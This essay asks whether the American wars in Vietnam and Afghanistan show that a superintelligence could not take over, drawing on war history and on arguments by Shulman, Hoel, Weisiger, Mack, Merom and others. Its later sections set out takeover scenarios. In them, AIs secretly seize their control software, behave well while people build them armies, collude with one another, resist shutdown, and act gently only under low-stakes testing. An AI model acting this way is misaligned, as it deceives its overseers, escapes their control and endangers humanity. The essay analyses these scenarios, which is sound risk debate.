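# The Vietnam and Afghanistan analogies in arguments about AI takeover

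## The two wars and the idea of an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, by force or by other means. Discussions of it usually involve a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers and other people want. Such an AI only needs a goal that people would stop it from achieving, and it need not hate anyone. It is often also a superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including strategy.

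Arguments about whether a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity often cite the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. In both, the United States fought a far weaker enemy for years and withdrew without achieving its goals. Some skeptics about AI takeover reason that if the United States could not subdue the Viet Cong or the Taliban, a superintelligence could not subdue all of humanity. Others reply that the Americans lost because of domestic politics, limited aims and moral restraint, and that a hostile AI would have none of these constraints.

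The skeptics' argument depends on a distinction between conquering a country and holding it. Conquering means beating its organized armies and driving out its government, while holding means keeping the population under control afterward. An invader can succeed at the first and still fail at the second. In 2001 the United States drove the Taliban from power in less than two months, but it failed to keep them out despite trying for almost twenty years.

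### Vietnam

After 1954 Vietnam had a communist government in the North and an anti-communist one in the South. *Transition, November 1968–December 1969* (Traas 2018), a US Army history, describes the American mission as maintaining an independent and non-communist South Vietnam. The United States therefore set out to help a friendly government in Saigon hold its own territory, not to conquer a country.

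That government had two enemies, the National Liberation Front (NLF) and the regular army of North Vietnam. The NLF was a communist-led southern movement whose fighters the Americans called the Viet Cong. It waged an insurgency, a prolonged armed struggle by a weaker group that avoids open battle and hides among the population. Counterinsurgency is the effort of a government or occupier to defeat an insurgency. The North Vietnamese army sent whole units south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos. Much of the confusion in later comparisons comes from forgetting this army.

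Nearly all the surviving statistics on the Vietnam War come from the US government. In *The War in Numbers*, the historian Edwin Moïse separates the sound ones from the bad ones. The number of American military personnel in South Vietnam rose from roughly 1,000 at the start of 1961 to 23,300 at the end of 1964 and 184,300 a year later. It peaked at 543,000 in April 1969. About 2.6 million Americans served there in all.

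Even so, the United States fought a limited war, meaning that it committed only part of its resources, for aims short of its own survival. Its army in Vietnam was enormous compared with the forces in other limited wars. American strength in Korea never rose much above 300,000, and the Soviet force in Afghanistan in the 1980s numbered about 115,000. But Moïse points out that the army in Vietnam was not enormous compared with what the United States could have sent. President Truman drafted 551,806 men in 1951, during the Korean War. President Johnson never drafted more than 382,010 in a year, from a larger pool of young men, and never called up the reserves on a large scale. The U.S. government also did not let its generals launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos.

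The bombing had limits too, though the totals make them harder to see. Between 1964 and 1973, American fighter-bombers and B-52s dropped about 6.7 million tons of munitions on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. This was roughly twice the combined tonnage that the United States and Britain dropped on Europe and the United States dropped in the Pacific during World War II. Nearly half of the 6.7 million tons fell on South Vietnam, the country the Americans were defending.

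About 58,000 American military personnel died in the Vietnam War, some 47,000 of them by enemy action. South Vietnam lost about 171,000 soldiers to enemy action from 1965 to 1972 alone. The figures for the communist side are less certain. The United States claimed 851,000 killed in those years, and the Vietnamese government later gave 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. American officers inflated their body counts, sometimes wildly, but Moïse thinks at least as many deaths went uncounted as were invented. That would mean roughly twenty communist soldiers died for every American.

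From 1967 the Americans tried to measure control of the villages directly, as well as counting enemy dead. Their Hamlet Evaluation System sorted South Vietnam's hamlets into six grades, from those where the government had essentially eliminated the NLF and ran schools and clinics to those the NLF ruled openly. Some of the grades in between depended on the time of day. The NLF dominated some hamlets at night, for example, and government programs had little effect there even in daylight. In January 1967 the NLF had unambiguous control of 3,880 of 11,830 hamlets. By early 1970 it had 599 of 11,340, and the government had reasonable control of four-fifths, though fewer than 4 percent of hamlets received the top grade. Officers whose careers depended on progress inflated the grades somewhat, but Moïse still considers them more realistic than the body count.

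Between those two dates came the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam that began at the end of January 1968. American military intelligence had badly undercounted the attackers. It listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South for January 31, but by July it admitted that the true number had been 93,501. Very heavy combat continued without a break for twenty-one weeks and killed an average of 403 Americans a week. The communists gained territory in the early months but suffered casualties that seriously weakened them, and by the end of the year the government had retaken all of that territory and more.

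Historians have long agreed that Tet was a major military defeat for the communists but also a major political and psychological victory, according to Clayton Laurie in *Takes on Intelligence and the Vietnam War*, a review of three books for the CIA's journal. It was a political and psychological victory because American opinion turned against a war that U.S. leaders had consistently said they were winning.

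Political will in Washington weakened after Tet, well before the fighting slackened. People in this debate use the term to mean the readiness of a government and its supporters to keep bearing the burdens of a war. In February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Johnson for a force of about 732,000 by the end of the year, and Johnson allowed 537,000. On March 31 the president announced that he would not run for reelection and that he was substantially reducing the hostilities. But Moïse shows that the air war's monthly tonnage across Indochina rose by more than 15,000 tons in April and stayed near its peak until the late summer of 1969.

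Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, adopted a policy called "Vietnamization", which meant handing the war over to the South Vietnamese army. About 60,000 American troops left in 1969, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 28*, and by the end of 1972 only about 24,000 remained. The Paris accords of January 1973 ended the American part of the war. They also let 200,000 North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, according to *Conflict*, Michael Ard's (2024) review of the book of that name by David Petraeus and Andrew Roberts. The last American forces left on March 29, 1973.

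Saigon fell on April 30, 1975, to regular North Vietnamese divisions with tanks and artillery, not to the guerrillas of the 1960s. Moïse dates the war's shift toward conventional fighting to 1972.

### Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan began on October 7, 2001, less than a month after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. The US government's two initial objectives were to dismantle al-Qaeda and to stop the country from becoming a haven for terrorists, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office that Congress created in 2008 to audit the reconstruction effort. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed most of Afghanistan and had sheltered al-Qaeda, fell from power in November 2001.

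The aims then grew. American planners had expected to do little rebuilding, and the officer in charge of designing a new Afghan army assumed that US troops would be gone by 2004. But around 2003 what was left of the Taliban began a campaign of attacks. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) reports 372 enemy-initiated attacks in 2002 and more than 20,000 in every year from 2009 on. Officials reasoned that if the Taliban could come back, so could al-Qaeda. Keeping the Taliban out seemed to require building an Afghan government that people would support. Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, told SIGAR that without nation building "there is no way to ensure that al-Qaeda won't come back". The *Second Interim Report* (2025) of the Afghanistan War Commission, an independent body that Congress set up, describes the same path from a narrow counterterrorism mission to the building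 of a viable state.

American troop levels in Afghanistan rose as the war's aims grew, but with a delay. The first force was small, and from 2003 the invasion of Iraq diverted troops and money. Strategy reviews in 2003, 2006, 2008 and 2009 each concluded that the war needed more time and resources. A surge raised the American force to a peak of roughly 100,000 in 2010 and 2011, and President Obama withdrew the extra troops by the end of 2012. The United States sent more than 775,000 troops over the course of the war.

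American troops cleared territory during the surge that the Afghan government could not hold. SIGAR found that departing American units hastily handed contested districts to unprepared Afghan officials, and the Taliban moved back in. The government lost control of a further 16 percent of the country in the three years after October 2015, after which the Pentagon stopped tracking the figure. The Taliban also had a sanctuary in Pakistan. A sanctuary is territory that the occupier cannot or will not enter, where insurgents rest, train and receive supplies. It was hard for the Americans to do much about this because their own operations depended on access through Pakistan.

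In February 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar, that included a tentative date for American withdrawal. Talks between the Taliban and the Afghan government had not yet begun. After the signing, the Taliban increased their attacks. In April 2021, President Biden announced that all American troops would leave by September, whatever the Taliban did. That summer the Taliban seized more than a quarter of the country in a matter of weeks, as Afghan soldiers abandoned their posts or lost them. Kabul fell on August 15, and the last American troops flew out on August 30.

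The war in Afghanistan killed more than 2,450 American servicemembers and 1,144 allied troops. It also killed at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police and more than 48,000 civilians, a number that SIGAR thinks is probably much too low. The A-Mark Foundation's *Afghanistan War* cites an estimate of 176,206 total deaths by Neta Crawford and Catherine Lutz of the Costs of War project. Reconstruction cost about $145 billion, of which nearly $90 billion went to Afghan security forces. SIGAR's 2021 figure for the cost of the fighting was $837 billion, but its final report gave $763 billion.

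The table sets the two wars side by side. Most of its figures come from Moïse for Vietnam and from SIGAR for Afghanistan.

| | Vietnam | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| First American aim | Keep South Vietnam independent and non-communist | Dismantle al-Qaeda and deny terrorists a haven |
| Later course | Hand the fighting to the South Vietnamese army | Build an Afghan state that could keep the Taliban out |
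| Peak US troops | 543,000 (April 1969) | Roughly 100,000 (2010–2011) |
| Americans who served | About 2.6 million | More than 775,000 |
| US military deaths | About 58,000 | More than 2,450 |
| Deaths in the allied local forces | About 171,000 by enemy action (1965–1972) | At least 66,000 |
| Withdrawal agreement | Paris, January 1973 | Doha, February 2020 |
| Last US troops leave | March 29, 1973 | August 30, 2021 |
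| Capital falls | April 30, 1975 | August 15, 2021 |

### Losing the battles and winning the war

An insurgent force survives as long as new fighters replace the ones it loses, regardless of how many enemy soldiers it kills. A side could therefore lose twenty soldiers for each American it killed and still end up with the country.

American commanders in Vietnam understood this and tried to break the condition. They could not invade the North, so they put much of their hope in attrition. If communist losses outran recruitment, the force would shrink until its leaders gave up. The American figure of 851,000 killed in eight years is about 106,000 a year. In 1967 intelligence analysts' estimates of total communist strength in the South were heading toward well over 400,000, counting part-time militia and political staff. On those numbers, the communists had to replace about a quarter of their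 organization every year, and they did, with southern recruits and regulars from the North. After 1968 the losses hurt them badly but did not eliminate their force. Many of their units retreated to sanctuaries in Cambodia, according to Rufus Phillips, a former CIA and aid officer whose memoir is among the books that Laurie reviews.

The occupier, by contrast, has to keep committing soldiers and money for as long as the insurgents exist, or else leave behind an ally strong enough to manage without it. A power fighting a limited war can also give up and survive, which the government it is protecting cannot do. So the insurgents only need to survive until the foreign army leaves, and to be stronger at that point than the ally it leaves behind. They do not need to destroy that army, or even win a large battle against it.

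Both wars ended this way. South Vietnam lasted 25 months after the American withdrawal, while the Afghan republic fell before the withdrawal was complete. People still dispute why the United States left and whether staying longer would have changed anything, and the Afghanistan War Commission has postponed its final report until August 2027.

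## The case that insurgent victories count against AI takeover

In June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the skeptics' argument as a question, about as clearly as anyone has. He was interviewing Carl Shulman, who researches risks from advanced AI, about how AI systems might take over the world. Shulman had just described AIs allying with some human factions and making their armies far more effective. To illustrate how large a military advantage can be, he cited the American invasions of Iraq, recalling a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1 that he attributed in large part to better-aimed weapons.

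Patel objected that the Taliban had fought the Americans with AK rifles from five or six decades ago, had lost more people, and had won anyway. He said the Viet Cong had done the same with very old technology and a very poor society behind them. He asked whether these wars didn't show that better technology "isn't necessarily decisive in a conflict".

Shulman replied that the Americans had fought under ethical, legal and reputational constraints, and that an AI could use phones and cameras to find rebels. Patel agreed that the ethical and political considerations mattered. He added that the United States would have "technically won" if victory had been its only goal and it had used nuclear weapons on either country. So Patel, as the interviewer, was testing Shulman's scenario with an objection he did not commit himself to.

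His summary fits Afghanistan better than Vietnam. In Vietnam, a much poorer side outlasted a much richer one, but the poorer side included North Vietnam's regular army, so this was not a case of old rifles beating modern weapons.

### How common the argument is

Explicit published versions of this argument about a rogue AI, meaning a misaligned AI that has escaped human control, are hard to find. Perhaps the closest is the Libertarian Institute's *The Sapper in the Sewer* (2022), an essay on automated warfare that treats Vietnam as a war of managers and planners. It predicts that "technologically inferior humans will resist and perhaps overcome as they always have". But the essay's killing machines belong to governments, and "always" is wrong because many insurgencies lose.

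Other people make the same point without mentioning either war. In a comment thread at The Argument, an online magazine, one reader objected that planning better than other people is not the same as getting your way. The reader gave the example of academics, saying that many are much smarter than the people who run the country but gain almost nothing by it.

Academic surveys of skepticism contain little discussion of the idea. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts objections into six categories, none of them about war. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, lists points where people could still intervene once a superintelligence exists: the AI's dependence on humans for resources, the full automation of the economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and shutting the AI down. It does not list armed resistance by a conquered population.

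A related and much more common objection is that killing nearly all humans would be difficult. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who called this perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI. Forecasters pointed to the many people who already live in remote and harsh places. But people can survive there without having any say over humanity's future, so the objection applies to extinction, not to takeover.

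People probably make the insurgency argument mostly in conversation and in comment threads, though somebody may well have published it.

### What the argument claims

The argument needs four steps.

1. The United States was far stronger than the Viet Cong and the Taliban, and it still failed to subdue either.
2. It failed because subduing a population that hides its fighters is very hard for anyone, however strong.
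3. A superintelligence that tried to take over would have to subdue humanity in the same way.
4. So a superintelligence would probably fail, even if it were far stronger than humanity.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's first step. The argument depends mostly on why the Americans failed. If they failed because voters tired of the war, or because they refused to kill enough people, the two wars are poor evidence about an AI occupier that has no voters and no such scruples.

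The claim that an AI would have to subdue humanity is also open to doubt. The United States wanted friendly governments in Saigon and Kabul, which required the cooperation of living people. An AI might need much less from people. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two ways badly motivated AIs could take control. They might destroy humanity rapidly, or gradually gather power and resources until they controlled the future. In the gradual case, there may never be an invasion to resist.

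People also use the two wars to support three different conclusions, and these vary a lot in strength.

The most modest claim is that superior capability does not guarantee victory. Patel's question is about this claim, since he uses the word "necessarily". One counterexample refutes a guarantee, so if the history is right, nobody can infer that a superintelligence would win merely because it is more capable. This is a fair point against anyone who treats the outcome as obvious, but it doesn't show how likely a takeover is. Strong chess players sometimes lose to weaker ones, and this is no reason to bet on the weaker player. A believer in AI takeover can also easily revise the guarantee to say that a far more capable side wins when it puts no limits on how it fights. Neither Vietnam nor Afghanistan is a counterexample to that revised claim.

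A bolder conclusion is that conquering a country is easier than holding it, and Afghanistan is a good example. If this is also true for AI, a takeover scenario that ends when the armies surrender leaves out the hardest part. The AI would still have to police the survivors, who would have time to organize.

This conclusion is less reassuring than it seems, because it assumes that the AI has already defeated human governments and armies and that people are fighting as insurgents. The Taliban also regained power because the Americans withdrew. An insurgency that can't make the occupier leave may deny it full control for decades without ever governing.

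The most ambitious conclusion is that resistance can make the burdens of control outweigh its benefits. The United States could have kept troops in Afghanistan after 2021 but decided not to. Applied to AI, this would be a kind of deterrence. A superintelligence would presumably foresee the burdens of ruling people who refuse to be ruled, so it would never try, and humanity would be safe without having to win a war.

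Deterrence works here only if people can destroy something the AI cares about and the AI has a better option than fighting. The United States met both conditions, since it cared about its soldiers and its money and could leave Afghanistan and remain the richest country in the world. A misaligned AI might meet neither. Shulman suggests that AIs may not care much about losing individual copies, because training constantly creates and destroys copies. And if an AI expects people to shut it down once they discover its goals, leaving them in charge could look more dangerous than fighting them.

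### Scale and friction

The argument from scale is that if a few hundred thousand insurgents could outlast the United States, humanity as a whole should be far harder to subdue. The Viet Cong and the Taliban each fought in one poor country, whereas a superintelligence would face billions of people on every continent, along with states that have warplanes and nuclear weapons.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, makes this case in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He supposes, for the sake of argument, an AI 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on. He argues that intelligence decides a contest only when everything else is equal. If the AI plays chess with only its king and pawns, a casual player will beat it. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players build bases and armies in real time, he thinks a 30-second head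 start would probably let great human players win consistently. He considers conquering the world far more lopsided, because the AI starts with a single unit and humanity's bases already cover the map.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. Lee thinks a rogue AI would start with a massive material disadvantage against governments and large companies. He cites the Second World War, when discoveries by Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win, but none of the three ended up with much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept that power because only governments could mobilize the resources to turn the discoveries into weapons and decoded messages.

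Lee also expects humans to have AI on their side. If rival companies release models of similar ability within a few months of each other, a rogue AI would have to beat people advised by the second-best AI, which is much harder than beating people alone.

The argument from scale is strong against an AI that attacks early and alone. Hoel describes a "lone entity", and a lone entity with no army would probably lose. But AIs need not stay few. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that even AIs no smarter than humans could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also points out that AIs able to copy themselves could far outnumber people.

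Copies need computers to run on, and at first people own all the computers. Shulman answers that people might build the AI's forces for it. In his main scenario, the AIs secretly take over the software meant to control them, then behave well while governments and companies build data centers, robots and automated armies. Eventually the armies stop obeying orders. In that case the AI never has to play Hoel's game from the losing side. Shulman also assumes that all the AIs collude, which would include Lee's second-best AI. Much of the disagreement between Shulman and Lee depends on whether AIs would collude like this.

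The argument from numbers also depends on all humans being on the same side. Shulman mentions the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were locals with grievances against it. The United States also had local allies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and in both wars they lost far more soldiers than the Americans did. An AI might likewise win allies by offering some countries protection or new technology.

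Tanks, warplanes and nuclear weapons make humanity harder to conquer, but they also don't strengthen the insurgency argument, which is about holding conquered territory. That stage begins after the organized armies have lost, and by then the survivors would have roughly the weapons the Taliban had. Nuclear weapons would not help them then, but their numbers would, because an occupier needs more police to watch more people.

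Hoel adds that the human world is a chaotic system, and asks how an AI that can't predict next week's weather could conquer it. A reader replied under the essay that you don't need the forecast if your plan works in any weather. This seems right, though the reader gave no example of such a plan. The same reader still saw no need to worry, because staying alive is much easier for an AI than conquering the world, and a safe niche would bring it more benefit at less risk. This repeats the deterrence argument, which only works if people would leave the AI in its niche.

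Adam Elkus focuses more on how people behave than on how many there are. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), he borrows the term "friction" from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the resistance that plans meet in the real world. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely in secret with a small circle. He relied on informants and spies to predict how Ukrainians would react, and everyone along the chain told their superiors what they wanted to hear.

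Elkus thinks an AI that relied on people would run into the same trouble. People already cheat the software that manages them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for instance, colluded to trick the companies' algorithms into raising prices. He imagines a machine that simulates taking over the world, finds that people change their behavior whenever it builds a system to monitor them, and decides that ruling them isn't worth it.

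The Americans in Vietnam suffered from this kind of friction, since their own officers inflated the body counts and the hamlet grades. Elkus doesn't discuss counterinsurgency, but his point applies to it. The friction matters most for an AI that has to work through human agents. An AI with its own sensors and robots would depend less on what people chose to report. Elkus grants that none of his objections decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

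### The Emu War

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), disputing the idea that a superintelligence would be dangerous. He argued that intelligence doesn't reliably give you control over less intelligent creatures. For example, Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier, and Albert Einstein could have tried force, but that would not have depended on his intelligence.

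Cegłowski's "Argument From Emus" extends this from individuals to groups. In the 1930s, he says, Australia sent soldiers in trucks with mounted machine guns to help struggling farmers by massacring emus. In his telling, the emus acted as guerrillas, avoiding pitched battles and dispersing into the landscape, and they won.

He tells the story for laughs, and adds that Australia has never recovered. The story supports the claim that extermination is harder than it looks, but it gives very little support to the claim that a weaker group can keep control of its own future. Emus scatter when people shoot at them, which made them hard to kill but gave them no power over Australia. People still decided what to farm, where to put the fences and how much land to leave for the birds. If humanity ended up in the emus' position, most people would say that the AI had taken over.

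Australians were far more intelligent than the emus they fought, and a gap in intelligence is the one that matters most in arguments about superintelligence. The two American wars had no such gap. The Taliban and the Americans, for example, were equally intelligent but differed in wealth and technology. A skeptic who cites only Afghanistan has to explain why a contest between humans is a good guide to one between humans and something much smarter.

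In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from smarter-than-human AI, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It answers the emu example by saying that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People once fought rats with clubs and cats, but now use traps, poison and birth control. They could probably engineer a disease to kill every rat if they were not worried about side effects.

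The reply's other example is a method researchers have developed for eliminating mosquito populations, whose survival might otherwise seem to show that intelligence is no match for flight and thousands of eggs. The method is to release males carrying a gene that makes them father only sons. The sons inherit the gene and also father only sons, until too few females remain to sustain the population. On this view, one loss to the emus is weak evidence, because people can come back with a better method and the emus can't.

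This is a good answer to Cegłowski but a weaker one to Patel. Rats do not study poison and invent an antidote, whereas insurgents regularly study their enemy's weapons and find ways to counter them. In Afghanistan the two sides fought repeatedly for almost twenty years, and the side with more money and better technology did not gain a lasting advantage. MIRI's principle survives this because it is about intelligence and adaptability, not budgets. But the principle then depends on the AI learning faster than its human opponents. It also depends on the AI having enough encounters to learn from, and humans who caught a rogue AI after its first failed attempt might not allow it a second.

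### Governments armed with advanced AI

Writers on military affairs often use Vietnam and Afghanistan to warn about AI, but they usually mean states that use AI, not AI that acts for itself. Mahan (2021), writing in a US Air Force journal, suggests that both wars may show a country so attached to technology that it has lost sight of the people who fight. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) notes that the United States still invests heavily in technological supremacy even after Afghanistan exposed its limits. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy site, predicts that AI will gradually change insurgencies and other irregular wars over the coming decade but is unlikely to revolutionize them.

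In The Hill's *No, AI will not win the next war*, Air Force majors Adam Satterfield and Christopher Grimm cite helicopters in Vietnam as a precedent. Helicopters evacuated about 900,000 troops and greatly reduced the share of casualties who died, but they did not change the war's outcome, because the enemy was willing to absorb very heavy losses.

Feffer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, describes how the American military used Anthropic's model Claude to identify and prioritize targets in Iran and supply their coordinates. Iran responded by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which restricted oil and gas shipments and raised gasoline prices. Feffer compares this response to those of the Vietnamese who endured the bombing, the Iraqi insurgents who used roadside bombs, and the Taliban who outwaited the occupiers. He adds that the Americans might easily seize Kharg Island,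 which handles 90 percent of Iran's crude oil exports, but then find it very hard to hold under constant air attack.

The comparison with Iran is useful but loose, because Iran is a state with an army and a strategic location, and it did not have to hide among a conquered population. Iran's case showed that fast targeting does not quickly produce the political result a president wants, but not what would happen to a country that the attacker was prepared to destroy.

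Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the most careful version of this case. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he asks what a country would gain by being the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans across a wide range of mental work. He expects the military advantages to be real but smaller than people tend to imagine.

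He argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time in war, because each side tries to be unpredictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have failed disastrously if the French and British had caught on sooner. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have lost. Opponents also adapt, as Ukraine and Russia did when they countered each other's drones with jamming and simple nets. He adds that an AGI would not protect its owner from an enemy's nuclear weapons.

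Then Weisiger supposes that the country with AGI wins the conventional war anyway. He argues that the political limits on turning force into the outcomes a government wants would remain, and might even grow. A lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. Better propaganda would not solve the problem, because no message, however well worded, persuades people to act against their core interests. It might even make things worse, because once people suspected that messages favorable to the occupier came from an AGI, they would distrust them, and nationalist resistance would harden.

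In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) warns that countries might stumble into "long bloody wars that AI fails to win". But he puts the chance of AGI appearing at close to zero, so he is not claiming anything about what a superintelligence could do.

If Weisiger is right, the first country to build AGI could not easily use it to rule the world, and its rivals have less reason to panic or attack first. His conclusion is important, but it is much weaker than the claim that a rogue AI could not take over.

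Weisiger's AGI works for a government, which has soldiers it doesn't want to lose, a budget, allies, and usually some wish to see the conquered country govern itself in a friendly way. These constraints make it hard for the government to turn force into the outcome it wants. A rogue AI might want only to keep running and to use the land and power plants, and it would not need anyone to accept it as legitimate. Weisiger also has in mind a contest between countries, in which the other side has its own armies, scientists and often advanced AI. In Shulman's scenario, the AIs on every side have already stopped working for people.

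His point about propaganda applies to AI better than his other points do. People would probably distrust whatever a hostile AI said if they knew it was hostile and trying to persuade them, and Shulman agrees that people resist persuasion and that propaganda has limits. But this defense requires people to know, and an AI that waited quietly while they built its army would give them no propaganda to distrust.

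Weisiger's remark about Afghanistan and Iraq can also be used against skeptics of AI takeover. If the United States had enough military capacity and still failed, it lacked something else. The skeptics' case depends on this being something no occupier could supply, but their opponents say it was political will.

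## The case that the defeats were political

In his reply to Patel, Shulman said that American technology had been good enough to destroy any fixed position and to kill people anywhere. He said the occupying forces "could not trivially suppress insurgency and local person-to-person violence" because of their ethical, legal and reputational constraints. On this view, the wars show how much force the United States was willing to use rather than how much it had, so they are poor evidence about an occupier willing to use more.

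Calling the defeats political can mean two different things. The Americans may have refused to use methods that would have worked, or they may have cared too little about the outcome to keep accepting losses. A ruthless AI wouldn't have the first problem, but ruthlessness alone wouldn't give it enough reason to keep fighting.

### Unequal stakes

Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, based the explanation on the burdens of fighting. He began with the puzzle that modern armies were failing with far more force than colonial armies had needed to succeed. France had ruled Indochina, the colony that included Vietnam, for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 there and still lost, and the United States later sent half a million and also withdrew. Mack mostly set aside how guerrillas avoid destruction, which others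 had studied, and asked why the stronger power withdraws.

He begins his answer with the fact that the insurgents in these wars could not invade the stronger country. However many soldiers that country lost, it could raise more at home and send them. So the insurgents could win only by destroying its political ability to continue fighting. The same fact makes the stakes unequal, because the war is total for people living under occupation but limited for the occupier, whose survival is not in danger.

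Even at the peak, only about a quarter of one percent of the American population was in Vietnam. Mack thinks full mobilization was politically impossible, and that leaders also considered it unnecessary because they expected superior weapons to win. When the weapons don't win quickly, the war has to compete with everything else people want from their government. He says military spending automatically takes priority over civilian spending in a total war, but people are bound to argue about it in a limited war, because citizens bear the taxes, inflation and draft without seeing what the sacrifice is for. Soldiers can't always see the purpose either. American troops fought well in World War II, but in the last years in Vietnam some mutinied, deserted or murdered officers who insisted on dangerous patrols.

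These quarrels make the war more of a burden, because they use up time and support that leaders want for other things. Mack expects the balance at home to shift toward those who want to leave as long as the insurgents keep inflicting losses. The occupier can't easily escape this by changing tactics. Troops spread out to control territory become easy targets, but concentrating them leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops helps in the field but adds to the trouble at home.

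Algeria fits this account well. In the Battle of Algiers, the French general Jacques Massu destroyed the city network of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. France eventually had 400,000 men in the country, yet it gave Algeria up within a few years. Massu's widespread use of torture helped provoke opposition in France, but Mack says the opposition arose mainly from the war's harm to the French and secondarily from its harm to Algerians.

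Mack also thinks people ask fewer moral questions about a war when their own survival depends on it. The British public accepted the firebombing of Dresden in World War II, while many Americans protested against the use of napalm in Vietnam. He doesn't think this was because the British were more callous.

If he is right, the United States showed the ethical restraint that Shulman mentions partly because it could lose the war without grave harm to itself. That restraint was also limited, since American aircraft bombed Indochina heavily. This is a reason to doubt that an AI's scruples would protect people. An AI might behave gently in every low-stakes situation its developers put it in, but less gently once people threatened to shut it down.

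Mack offers his theory as a way of looking at these wars and says there are too few of them for the usual statistical tests. He builds it mainly from wars the insurgents won. Unequal stakes can't be the whole explanation, because rebels nearly always have more at stake than the empire they are fighting. In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, Gil Merom (2003) points out that rebels in the ancient world often faced extermination, which should have motivated them enormously, but they did much worse than rebels after 1945. He adds that the Kurds and the Tibetans have suffered more than the Algerians did and still have no state.

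### Casualties and brutality

Merom therefore looks for the cause of defeat inside the stronger country. He argues that democracies lose small wars because they find it extremely hard to escalate the violence enough to win. This explanation from restraint has three conditions. The state must depend on its society for soldiers (instrumental dependence). Part of that society must disagree with the state about how many deaths the war is worth and how brutally the army may behave (the normative difference). And the people who disagree must have real influence over policy, through the press, protest and elections (political relevance).

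The theory's central claim is that to win, a state needs its society to tolerate some combination of losing soldiers and hurting other people, and the less it will accept of one, the more it must accept of the other. Merom imagines two extreme societies that could hardly fight a ground war. One would accept any number of deaths on its own side but refuse to harm anyone, and the other would have no scruples about harming people but couldn't bear to lose its own soldiers.

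Real democracies are somewhere in between, and the trade-off works against them over time. As casualties mount, the government uses more firepower to protect its troops, which kills more civilians and turns more citizens against the war. If the government then lies about the war or suppresses protest, its critics begin to see the war as a threat to democracy itself. Merom traces this process in detail for France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon in the 1980s.

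Insurgents can also follow antiwar opinion in the country they are fighting. Merom quotes Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese commander and official, who said in 1995 that Hanoi's leaders had listened to world news on the radio every day to follow the American antiwar movement. He said the movement gave them confidence to hold on after battlefield defeats, and that "America lost because of its democracy." This is good evidence that Hanoi was counting on American opinion, though one official's account can't show that opinion decided the war.

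A 2004 review of Merom's book, *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, on the academic blog Crooked Timber notes that his theory also requires him to show that the stronger side generally wins when society does not resist the state's demands. Merom does say that states other than democracies are not prone to lose small wars, and that when they lose, it is mostly for ordinary military reasons. That claim can be tested against the record of empires and dictatorships.

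The review also restates the thesis in a way that should interest skeptics about AI takeover. In this version, democracies lose when the enemy resists so strongly that winning would take more resources than society will supply, or methods it will not accept. So Americans lost the will to fight only because the other side kept fighting.

*Great Powers, Small Wars* (Larisa Deriglazova, 2022) surveys conflicts since World War II between very unequal opponents, with case studies of British decolonization and the American war in Iraq. In those cases, economics, domestic politics and international pressure shaped military events more than military capacity did. But a government feels these pressures only if there is still somebody to fight, so the fighting matters even when the defeat is political.

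### Would total war have won?

Patel's remark about winning with nuclear weapons has a less extreme version. If the United States had fought Afghanistan as it fought Germany and Japan, committing all its resources and accepting any number of deaths, it would probably have won decisively, perhaps for less money than it spent over twenty years. The American economy was roughly a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's, and American weapons were better in every category.

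Whether this is true depends on what counts as winning. The United States had the means to destroy the Taliban along with much of the population. If winning means occupying the country indefinitely, a much larger American army could probably have kept the Taliban out of Kabul for as long as it stayed. Stopping the insurgency altogether would have been harder, because the Taliban had a sanctuary in Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

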